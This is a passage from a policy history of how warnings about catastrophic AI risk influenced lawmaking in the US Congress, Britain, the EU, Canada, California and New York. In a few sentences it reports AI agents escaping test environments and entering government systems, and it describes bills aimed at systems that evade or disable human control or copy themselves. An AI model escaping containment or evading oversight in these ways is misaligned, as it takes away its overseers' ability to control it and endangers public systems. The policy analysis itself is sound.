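However, the study does not establish that industry witnesses gave senators these beliefs. Leach quotes an executive from the chipmaker Nvidia saying that the AI "genie is already out of the bottle", and then Booker using the same metaphor. But Booker said it in May 2023, four months before the executive testified. Leach also quotes Klobuchar on the need for an "American way of putting things in place", but Klobuchar said this in July, before any of that day's witnesses had spoken. Both senators may have picked up the ideas from industry elsewhere, or from American politics.

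Leach also goes too far in describing the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Her table places eight of the 21 in the industry alone and three more partly in it, including Bengio and Marcus, who both wanted much stricter rules. She did not report how often each belief appeared, and the selected quotations make it hard to judge how many exchanges contradicted those beliefs.

### Were companies using safety to write their own rules?

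Some critics suspected AI companies of warning about catastrophe to get rules that would keep out smaller rivals, the kind Marcus had described in May. Companies that sell access to their models could also gain from restrictions on rivals that publish theirs for free. Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation, a guest at the sixth forum, told Tech Policy Press that some attacks on open models were "unwarranted and unwise, and possibly self-interested".

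Guests at the doomsday forum quickly dismissed this suspicion, according to people who were there. Their main evidence would be that people with nothing to sell gave the same warnings. Bengio had supported open-source software throughout his career, yet he told senators in July that governments should stop companies from releasing more of the largest models as open source. Amodei, whose company did have something to gain, agreed with him about future models but thought the risks from existing open ones were fairly limited. We can't tell Amodei's motives from this, but his warning could be correct even if he would profit from the remedy.

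Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture. In 15 interviews, the experts identified agenda-setting as a way for companies to gain influence. They worried mainly that companies would obtain weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others, rather than strict licences that shut out competitors. The interviews show what the experts suspected but can't show how often companies succeeded.

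Congressional staff were another possible channel of influence. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying for fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Much of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded research on catastrophic AI risk. The foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Horizon denied telling its fellows which policies to support. That December Politico reported that technology companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google had helped fund other AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

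Fellows can have more influence than a witness because they may draft questions and bills for months after a hearing ends. But the two programmes had funders with different interests, and the reports did not identify a law that either group had secured.

Congress never created a licence, which counts against the claim that companies captured it through licensing. Altman also dropped his support for government approval in 2025, when a company determined to shut out rivals would probably have kept asking for it. His change of position fits better with a company that offered to accept rules when they seemed likely and lost interest once they no longer did. The request for $32 billion a year served industry more directly, and its supporters justified it mostly by competition with China rather than by safety.

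### What the executive branch created

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, while Schumer's forums were still under way. He used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to require companies to tell the government when they trained models above the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold and to share their safety test results. He set the threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data.

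That lower threshold is a distinctive detail that fits Amodei's warning about biological weapons. He had told the Senate in July that Anthropic had briefed government officials on its findings and that all of them found the results disquieting. Private briefings may therefore have influenced the order more than his public testimony did, though biosecurity specialists had their own contacts in the White House. The order also covered bias, workers and privacy.

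The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute two days later and placed it within NIST. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before release. This was a voluntary version of the government testing Amodei had asked for, and the institute could not block a release.

Congress gave the U.S. AI Safety Institute little support. It let NIST spend up to $10 million on the institute in 2024. Senators Maria Cantwell and Todd Young sponsored a bill to establish the institute in law, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved it that July, but the full Senate never voted on it.

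President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department kept the institute but in June renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". Its staff remained responsible for testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, which the department now described as national security risks.

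## Britain, the European Union and Canada

Several of the people who warned the US Senate in 2023 gave similar warnings in other capitals. Altman and Amodei met the British prime minister, Russell gave evidence to the House of Lords, and Bengio testified in Ottawa. But they faced different institutions. A British prime minister can create a public body within months, but the government controls most of Parliament's time, so ordinary members who believe a warning can rarely turn it into law. The European Union (EU) had published a draft AI law in 2021. Canada had a bill too, but its minority government could fall before passing it.

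### How three British committees ranked the danger

Three parliamentary reports show how British legislators' views developed. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* in 2016. In the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK* in 2018, and the Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* in 2024.

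| | Evidence received | Treatment of catastrophic risk | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons, 2016 | 67 written submissions, 12 witnesses | A remark in the introduction | A standing commission on AI |
| Lords, 2018 | 223 written submissions, 57 witnesses | Set aside in favour of "more mundane" risks | Five ethical principles, with no law specific to AI |
| Lords, 2024 | Over 900 pages of written evidence, 41 witnesses | Unlikely within three years, but not ruled out | More support for business, and compulsory tests for the riskiest models |

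The MPs of 2016 had asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. They started their inquiry because it could not produce one, not in response to a warning. They quoted an article by Hawking, Russell and two other scientists, who thought that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be a terrible mistake. But most of their report is about jobs, skills, bias, privacy and liability.

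Four institutes concerned with existential risk, including the Future of Life Institute, sent the MPs joint evidence. They proposed a commission like the one Mary Warnock led on the ethics of IVF in the 1980s. Owen Cotton-Barratt, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also testified in person. The Science and Technology Committee cited him on patients' privacy and on why nobody could fully explain the moves of AlphaGo, a program that had beaten a champion at the board game Go. The MPs then recommended a standing commission, which Nesta, an innovation charity, had also suggested. The institutes may have helped win support for the commission, but the MPs wanted it mainly for reasons other than the risk of extinction.

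The House of Lords AI Committee was more dismissive in 2018. It had received *Lords AI Committee written evidence* from Beard and other researchers at Cambridge's existential-risk centre. But it concluded that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality", citing the view of Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge that there had been little or no progress towards general AI. The committee did recommend a global summit on norms for AI. Britain held one five years later, and it focused largely on the kind of risk the committee had set aside.

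By 2024 the Lords were treating the subject at greater length. Their Communications and Digital Committee defined a catastrophe as something on the scale of 1,000 deaths or £10 billion in damage, and considered how AI might contribute to one through pathogens, cyber weapons or the failure of essential services. The committee considered existential risk separately. It was almost certain that no existential disaster would happen within three years, thought it highly likely that none would within ten, and called wider concerns about the risk "exaggerated". UK Parliament's *AI large language models have started a global discussion*, a summary for the public, states that a "robot apocalypse is not likely".

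The committee had heard conflicting evidence. Russell told the peers that language models were only "a piece of the puzzle" because they could not make and carry out long-term plans, but he could not be sure that fixing this would take more than 20 years. Phil Blunsom, the chief scientist of the AI company Cohere, saw no strong existential risk from such models. The peers' conclusion was closer to Blunsom's. Wooldridge was by then the committee's specialist adviser, a role that gives an expert more contact with a report's drafters than a witness has. Nobody outside the committee can tell how much he affected its judgement.

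Russell may have had more success with a narrower argument, that companies should be designing safe systems instead of adding safeguards to unsafe ones. The peers asked the government's AI Safety Institute to encourage systems that are "safe by design, rather than focusing on retrospective guardrails". This is close to Russell's argument, but John McDermid, an expert on safety-critical systems, had told them something similar about aircraft software.

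The peers also thought it naïve to rely on voluntary commitments from a few companies, so they wanted compulsory tests for the riskiest models. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, had told them that there were no agreed warning signs of an AI catastrophe, which could worry even peers who did not share Russell's fears.

US senators had heard the technologists' warnings but created nothing in response. In Britain, the technologists persuaded ministers first, and many legislators thought ministers had listened too much. These legislators' main complaint was that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety".

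### Sunak, the taskforce and Bletchley Park

On 24 May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis in Downing Street. Their joint statement listed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Two months earlier, Sunak's government had published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law.

The Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute, predated the meeting. Ministers had announced it in March and given it £100 million in April. At first they described its job as building British capability and getting companies and public services to adopt reliable AI. After the meeting, safety research became its main work. In June Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth to lead it. Hogarth was an investor who had recently written in the *Financial Times* about the danger of a race to "God-like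 AI". That month Sunak also said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. Bengio joined the taskforce's advisory board.

The technologists therefore probably influenced what the taskforce did more than the decision to create it. Other causes are also plausible. Sunak wanted Britain to have a leading role in technology after leaving the EU, and no other country had hosted a summit on AI safety.

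Prime Minister Rishi Sunak held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that also mentioned bias and privacy. More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals had complained beforehand that the summit was neglecting workers and people already harmed by AI.

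At the summit, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, a change that required no vote in Parliament. He had said the week before that Britain would not "rush to regulate". The Institute began with far more money than its American counterpart, but it too could test a company's model only if the company agreed.

The Institute continued after Labour took office in July 2024. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A year earlier, the Lords committee had asked it to develop ways of finding and reducing discrimination. Ministers kept its work on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which they now described as security.

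### Briefing Parliament one member at a time

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence (AI that exceeds the best humans at essentially all intellectual tasks), began contacting British parliamentarians in late 2024. Its staff emailed members they did not know, briefed those who agreed to meet, and asked them to sign a public statement. They then asked supporters to speak publicly or take action in Parliament. The staff explained in *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* that they wanted a signature as a "tangible, verifiable signal" that a member understood and cared about the issue.

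The fullest figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an assessment by lgonza and a colleague. Both belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they disclosed. By 5 May 2026, about three ControlAI staff working on British policy had held more than 160 meetings, and 125 politicians had signed. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. The MPs who signed made up roughly 7% of the Commons. ControlAI also briefed the prime minister's office.

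About 48.5% of politicians who had not supported the campaign before a meeting signed afterward. This is better evidence of influence than most hearings provide, because it compares what politicians did before and after a particular conversation. However, the figure leaves out everyone who ignored the email, and politicians who agreed to a meeting were probably more open to the message than those who did not.

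The signatories also had less to lose than it might seem. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* asks Britain to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", a promise Labour itself had made. In the July 2024 King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, ministers pledged to seek "appropriate legislation" for the developers of such models, BusinessCloud reported. A Labour MP could therefore sign simply because she wanted her government to keep its promise, without believing that AI might cause extinction.

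Few members of the public would recognise the people who gave these briefings, but the campaign statement begins by citing the Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs who signed the 2023 extinction statement. Lobbyists were still using those names three years later to ask for a law. This suggests that an open letter can have an effect long after the press loses interest, if somebody keeps taking it to legislators.

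lgonza and their co-author compared the campaign with eight others and found that it recruited politicians unusually fast. For example, Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, had signed up 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years. The comparison is rough, since the campaigns asked for very different commitments. A later comparison in the same article may matter more. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, British ministers recorded at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. The authors caution that ministers are supposed to meet companies. But ministers decide which bills get time, and ControlAI had mainly been persuading members who don't.

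The campaign did change what some parliamentarians talked about. The Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction. In one, on 8 January 2026, a peer urged ministers to recognise the extinction threat and prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain, according to Westminster Brief's *AI systems risks*. The peer also recommended the film *Ex Machina*, in which an AI does not let people switch it off. By July Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP, was "leading the charge" in the Lords, wrote Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

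### A bill without the government's support

In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to a government cyber security bill. It would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system in an emergency that threatened lives, infrastructure or national security. Such a power might have seemed far-fetched six months earlier. ControlAI helped to draft the amendment, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The Commons had not considered it by early May.

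That month's King's Speech contained no AI bill, as IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026) noted. Labour had been putting off its promised law for almost two years. The *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it partly to align with the Trump administration.

On 8 September Sobel introduced a separate bill, written by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence, under a rule that lets an ordinary MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the bill covers systems that could seriously damage national security by getting round or disabling the human authorities meant to control them. It would create criminal offences, monitor and restrict work towards such systems, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

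Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government had already declined to back the bill, although it was exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

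Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, argued that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a technology lawyer, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law (*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026). A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks being sued by the owners, but that is not a prohibition.

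ControlAI has a strong claim to credit for the bill's introduction, since its staff wrote the text and had been briefing Parliament for nearly two years. Its claim to credit for the attention the bill received is weaker, because by September AI agents had reportedly attacked government systems abroad and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned with a public warning. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) linked the British bill and a planned American one to growing fears of systems escaping human control. Those events came too late to explain the 125 signatures ControlAI had collected by May.

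Two parliamentary committees asked for legislation that autumn. The joint committee on human rights wanted a comprehensive AI bill because it thought existing law could not protect people's rights, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026). In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the country's protection against frontier AI. For example, the government had no legal right to access models before release and no power to halt a dangerous one, and companies did not have to report serious incidents.

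The MPs began with recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped from test environments and entered government systems, and quoted the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, on AI and biological weapons. Their predecessors in 2016 had relied on a quotation from Hawking about the distant future. In Kingdon's terms, catastrophic risk had become a recognised problem with several proposals for addressing it, but ministers were still unwilling to legislate. Sobel's bill was due for its second reading on 13 November. On 18 November, the committee reported that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

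### The European Union already had a draft

The European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. It would have banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by public authorities, and placed duties on "high-risk" ones. These included software that screens job applicants, helps decide who gets promoted or dismissed, or monitors workers. Developers of high-risk systems would have had to examine their training data for possible bias. The open letters and testimony of 2023 therefore can't explain the Act's main rules on bias and employment. The employment rules also do little about labour risk, because they protect people from unfair software rather than from losing their jobs to it.

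The European Commission's 2021 draft AI Act contained no specific duties for general-purpose models and nothing about losing control of AI, although some people in Brussels had already heard the argument about that risk. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, had sat on the 52-member expert group that advised the Commission on AI from 2018. The Institute began lobbying for rules on general-purpose systems soon after the draft came out.

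National governments then added some duties for such systems to their version of the Act, agreed in December 2022. The two members of the European Parliament (MEPs) leading its work on the Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, circulated their own proposals in mid-March 2023. This was about a week before the date on the pause letter, so the letter did not give them the idea.

On 17 April, Benifei, Tudorache and ten other MEPs replied to the pause letter with an open letter of their own. They rejected some of its more alarmist statements but agreed with its "core message" that powerful AI needed significant political attention. They promised rules specifically for foundation models and asked the presidents of the Commission and the United States to call a global summit. Unlike most members of Congress, the MEPs had a good reason to respond, because they were writing a law and could use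 the pause letter to argue for provisions they already wanted.

### Lobbying over the most powerful models

Critics of biased AI, as well as people worried about extinction, supported covering general-purpose models. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute published a brief in favour of doing so, which Timnit Gebru and other such critics signed. They argued that a company should not be able to pass responsibility for its model's flaws to whoever built a product on it.

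OpenAI, by contrast, had told EU officials in 2022 that its general-purpose systems were not in themselves high-risk, according to documents that TIME published in June 2023. On 24 May 2023, the day he met Sunak and eight days after he asked the Senate for licensing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat within two days. Altman could consistently support licences for future systems and oppose heavy duties on existing ones, but the episode suggests that a company's general call for regulation does not reliably predict how it will respond to a specific law.

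In June, more than 150 executives from companies such as Siemens, Renault and Airbus warned that Parliament's version would damage Europe's competitiveness. France, Germany and Italy posed the most serious threat in November, when they proposed replacing binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct. France had a promising AI company in Mistral, whose advisers included a former French digital minister, and Germany had Aleph Alpha.

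The negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. All developers of general-purpose models have to document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Under the Act, a model is presumed to belong in this group if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train it. A company can try to rebut this presumption, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

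The threshold was ten times lower than the one in Biden's executive order of six weeks earlier, and it resembled the computing threshold that Altman had suggested to the Senate. It also suited governments that wanted to protect smaller European companies. Parliament had proposed duties for every foundation model, and a threshold limited the heaviest duties to a few models. People who feared catastrophe and people lobbying for lighter rules therefore both had reason to support a threshold.

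The description of systemic risk in the Act's introductory text is a better clue to the technologists' influence. It mentions biological weapons, loss of control, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Altman had told the Senate about self-copying models in May, and the 2021 draft had contained nothing similar. However, much of the wording closely follows a code of conduct that the G7 governments published in October. The technologists' worries seem to have reached European law largely through other governments, so the wording is hard to credit to any one witness or letter.

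### Bengio helps to write the code

The Act left much of the detail to a code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply. The Commission's new AI Office appointed independent experts to draft it, and made Bengio chair of the group working on technical ways to reduce systemic risks. Bengio, who could only recommend rules when he testified to the Senate, was now helping to write them, much as Schmidt's commissioners had drafted provisions for the American defence act.

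The final code, published in July 2025, requires signatories to consider four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An earlier draft had included large-scale discrimination, but the drafters moved it to a list of risks that companies need to consider only where relevant. The Act's rules for hiring and other high-risk uses still covered bias. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused but still had to comply with the Act.

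The EU enacted the kind of binding duties that Congress had discussed and dropped. It already had a bill in progress when ChatGPT appeared, and its negotiators wanted to finish before the European elections of June 2024. The fame of the people giving warnings does not explain the difference, because the same people had warned both legislatures.

### Canada had a bill and lost it

Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. The act would have required companies to reduce the risks of harm and "biased output" from high-impact systems, although ministers left the definition of "high-impact" for later. Like the European Union's draft from before ChatGPT, the bill addressed bias but not catastrophe. In late 2023 François-Philippe Champagne, the industry minister, proposed amendments that listed employment decisions among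 the high-impact uses and added duties for general-purpose systems.

Bengio testified to the House of Commons industry committee on 5 February 2024. He was probably the best-known AI researcher living in Canada, and had already signed an open letter with dozens of colleagues and executives urging Parliament to pass the bill. He told MPs that AI could surpass human abilities within two decades, or possibly within a few years, and that society was not ready. He wanted them to pass the law quickly, even if it was imperfect. He also proposed that developers register their most capable systems with the government and prove that they were safe, so that companies rather than taxpayers would bear the cost.

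Champagne had proposed the duties for general-purpose systems before Bengio spoke, so his testimony cannot have prompted them. Bengio could have influenced the minister earlier, since he had co-chaired the government's advisory council on AI. Other witnesses disagreed that speed was the priority. Civil society groups objected that ministers had barely consulted the public, that the bill did not cover government agencies, and that the minister who promoted the AI industry would also oversee its regulation. Some wanted Parliament to remove the AI part of the bill and start again.

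The committee spent months on the privacy sections and never finished the bill. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and suspended Parliament, which ended the bill. Arguments about AI did not decide the outcome. If the committee had worked faster, Canada might have had a law that both critics and supporters considered flawed. Ministers had, however, launched a Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years and, as in Britain, without a new act of Parliament.

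Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, appointed Evan Solomon as minister for AI. Solomon said in June 2025 that the government would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation, but Parliament heard more of the warnings than before. One ControlAI staff member met about 100 Canadian lawmakers in nine months, according to lgonza, and a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence followed. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) lists among the witnesses Malo Bourgon, who had given Schumer his estimate of the probability of doom, and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. ControlAI credits its own briefings for the hearings. This is plausible, since its staff were among the witnesses, but a campaign group has an interest in claiming such credit.

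In 2026 a group of Canadian MPs and senators from several parties signed a statement calling for a verifiable international ban on superintelligence. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* records that they compared the risk to nuclear war. A bill to regulate AI systems within Canada had died in 2025, and the country still had no general AI law when the signatories asked their government to negotiate a ban with countries that had far more computing power.

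## The American states: California's safety bills, New York and Colorado

In 2018, California's legislators endorsed the 23 Asilomar principles without placing a duty on anyone. In 2024, they voted to require AI companies to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Colorado's legislators voted the same year to require companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems. Famous researchers argued publicly over the California bill for months but played little part in the Colorado debate.

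### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. Its outside sponsors included the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement nine months earlier.

The final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) covered models that cost over $100 million to train and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same operations threshold as in Biden's executive order. In June 2024, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced existing models had used about a tenth as many operations, so the bill mainly applied to future models.

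Legislators listed the "critical harms" they wanted developers to prevent. One was mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Others included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or an AI system that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

The developer's duties followed the life of a model:

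- Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety plan, with trade secrets removed.
- Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one.
- From 2026 it had to hire an outside auditor every year. It also had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, and could not punish employees who reported dangers to the state.

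Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to check who their biggest customers were. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the computing threshold.

The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. The main fines applied only if the violation had caused death, injury or loss of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. A company that had spent $200 million on that computing power could be fined up to $20 million the first time and $60 million the next, and could also owe damages. A developer was not automatically liable for a catastrophe, because a court would consider whether it had taken reasonable care.

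Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023. Wiener's bill didn't require licences, but OpenAI opposed it and argued that Congress should handle the subject.

### Eminent researchers on both sides

On 7 August 2024 Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to the governor and legislative leaders in support of the bill. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called it "remarkably light-touch" and thought some catastrophic risks could emerge within years. They also argued that if the risks were science fiction, as some investors claimed, companies should not mind being accountable for them. But a company would have to pay for audits and lawyers even if no catastrophe ever happened, which weakens this argument.

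Musk endorsed the bill on 26 August, calling the decision "a tough call" (Fortune, 2024). In September, employees of leading AI companies published a statement supporting it. The signatories included Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, and the head of legal at Musk's AI company, xAI, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

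The opponents were also eminent. By mid-July they included Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team; Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist; and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose image collection helped start the boom in neural networks (Fortune (2024)). LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio.

Li (2024) made the fullest case against the bill in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, published the day before the professors' letter. She argued that developers could not predict every misuse of their models, so they would become defensive and share less. She expected a compulsory "kill switch" to frighten programmers away from open models, which university researchers rely on. She also objected that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes.

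Li's point about the kill switch was out of date. Committee staff had explained in June that a developer would need to shut down only the copies it controlled, so downloaded models would not contain a switch. Her point about liability was stronger. A developer that published a model had to take reasonable care over versions that other people modified cheaply, and nobody knew how a court would apply that standard to a model anyone could download. In a reply, Bengio (2024) said he respected Li's work but considered the bill a "measured first step".

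Several participants had interests of their own. LeCun's employer published its models for free download and was lobbying against the bill. Li had recently started a company with money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that also opposed the bill. Among the bill's supporters, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had co-founded a firm that sold AI safety testing. He gave up his stake during the debate.

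### How legislators used the names

Open letters reached the Assembly through committee staff, whose June analysis begins with three paragraphs from "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which current and former AI company employees had published that month. The staff also quoted the pause letter at length and the extinction statement in full, and named famous signatories of both. The staff concluded that the bill was a strong framework for dealing with the risk of losing control of AI.

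The employees' letter, which asked companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns, may also have influenced the bill. The committee's June summary listed no such duty, but the final version required an anonymous internal process with monthly updates. The match is fairly specific, although the idea could also have come from the anonymous hotlines that American companies already run for accounting complaints.

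Members of Congress cited experts who opposed the bill. Zoe Lofgren, a Silicon Valley Democrat and the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August. She told him that she rarely contacted the state legislature and had not expected the bill to move quickly (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). A week later, she and seven other Californian Democrats asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. They complained that it neglected misinformation and deepfakes and was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks" (quoted in Roll Call, *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill*, 2024).

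Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) then wrote to the Assembly's speaker that the tests the bill relied on were badly underdeveloped. They preferred federal controls on the physical tools for making weapons. They cited the linguist Emily Bender, a critic of exaggerated claims about AI, who had testified to the House in October 2023. But they liked the bill's whistleblower protections and its plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, said on KQED, a San Francisco radio station, that the bill was as "well-intentioned as it is ill-informed."

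Business groups found Li just as useful, and the state's Chamber of Commerce quoted her article within three days (CalChamber, 2024). But companies had plenty of influence without her. Google and Meta both wrote to legislators against the bill, and more than 130 startup founders signed a letter warning that it could "kill California tech", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024).

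### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. Bustamante reports that Wiener weakened it on 15 August in response to industry advice, removing a proposed regulatory division and the penalty for perjury. The Assembly passed it on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the amended version by 30 to 9.

The first Senate vote took place 11 weeks before the August letter, so the letter can't have influenced it. Hinton and Bengio had backed the bill before August, as Pillay and Booth (2024) noted, so their support may have helped a little in May. But opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine when their campaign was most active, even though Wiener had made the bill milder. The endorsements may have prevented a larger loss of support, but there is no sign that they won new votes.

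Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it regulated models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous, and said this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not anyone was using the model for risky decisions. But he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve.

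After the governor, a member of Wiener's own party, vetoed the bill, Wiener's office pointed out that the two most cited AI researchers of all time had supported it (California State Senate).

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to advise the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Li, one of the bill's best-known critics, led the resulting working group with the Berkeley computer scientist Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. The group's task was to work out what should replace the bill.

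The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report in June. Its members recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders be able to check those claims, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that the state collect reports of serious incidents. They also wrote that evidence that AI could help people make biological and other weapons had grown since the veto.

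Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025. By the end of February it covered only whistleblowers and CalCompute, the two parts of SB 1047 that Lofgren had liked. In July, after the final report, he added duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the amended bill "narrower than its predecessor" and noted that it required developers to explain how they managed catastrophic risk but did not prescribe how they should manage it. Anthropic endorsed it in September, and Newsom signed it on the 29th, exactly a year after his veto.

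| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, costing over $100 million | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, mainly for staff who work on safety |
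| Plan for CalCompute | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Checks on computing customers | Yes | No |
| Board of Frontier Models | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training computation costs, or 30% for repeat violations, plus damages | $1 million per violation |

Both bills used the same computing threshold, so Newsom's objection to regulating models by size can't fully explain the veto. SB 53 also dropped the duty to prevent catastrophes and the large fines for failing to do so, a change that probably mattered more to him and certainly mattered more to companies. Under SB 53, a developer must follow the safety plan it publishes, but it largely decides what goes in the plan.

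The working group probably influenced SB 53. Wiener added the new duties only after its report, and they match its recommendations on disclosure and incidents. SB 1047 had already proposed requiring published plans and incident reports, but the group helped determine which parts of that bill could become law. Li had more influence through the group than through her opinion article.

### New York follows California

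In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assemblyman Alex Bores, a former data scientist, and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Hinton and Bengio supported this bill too. Like SB 1047, it would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

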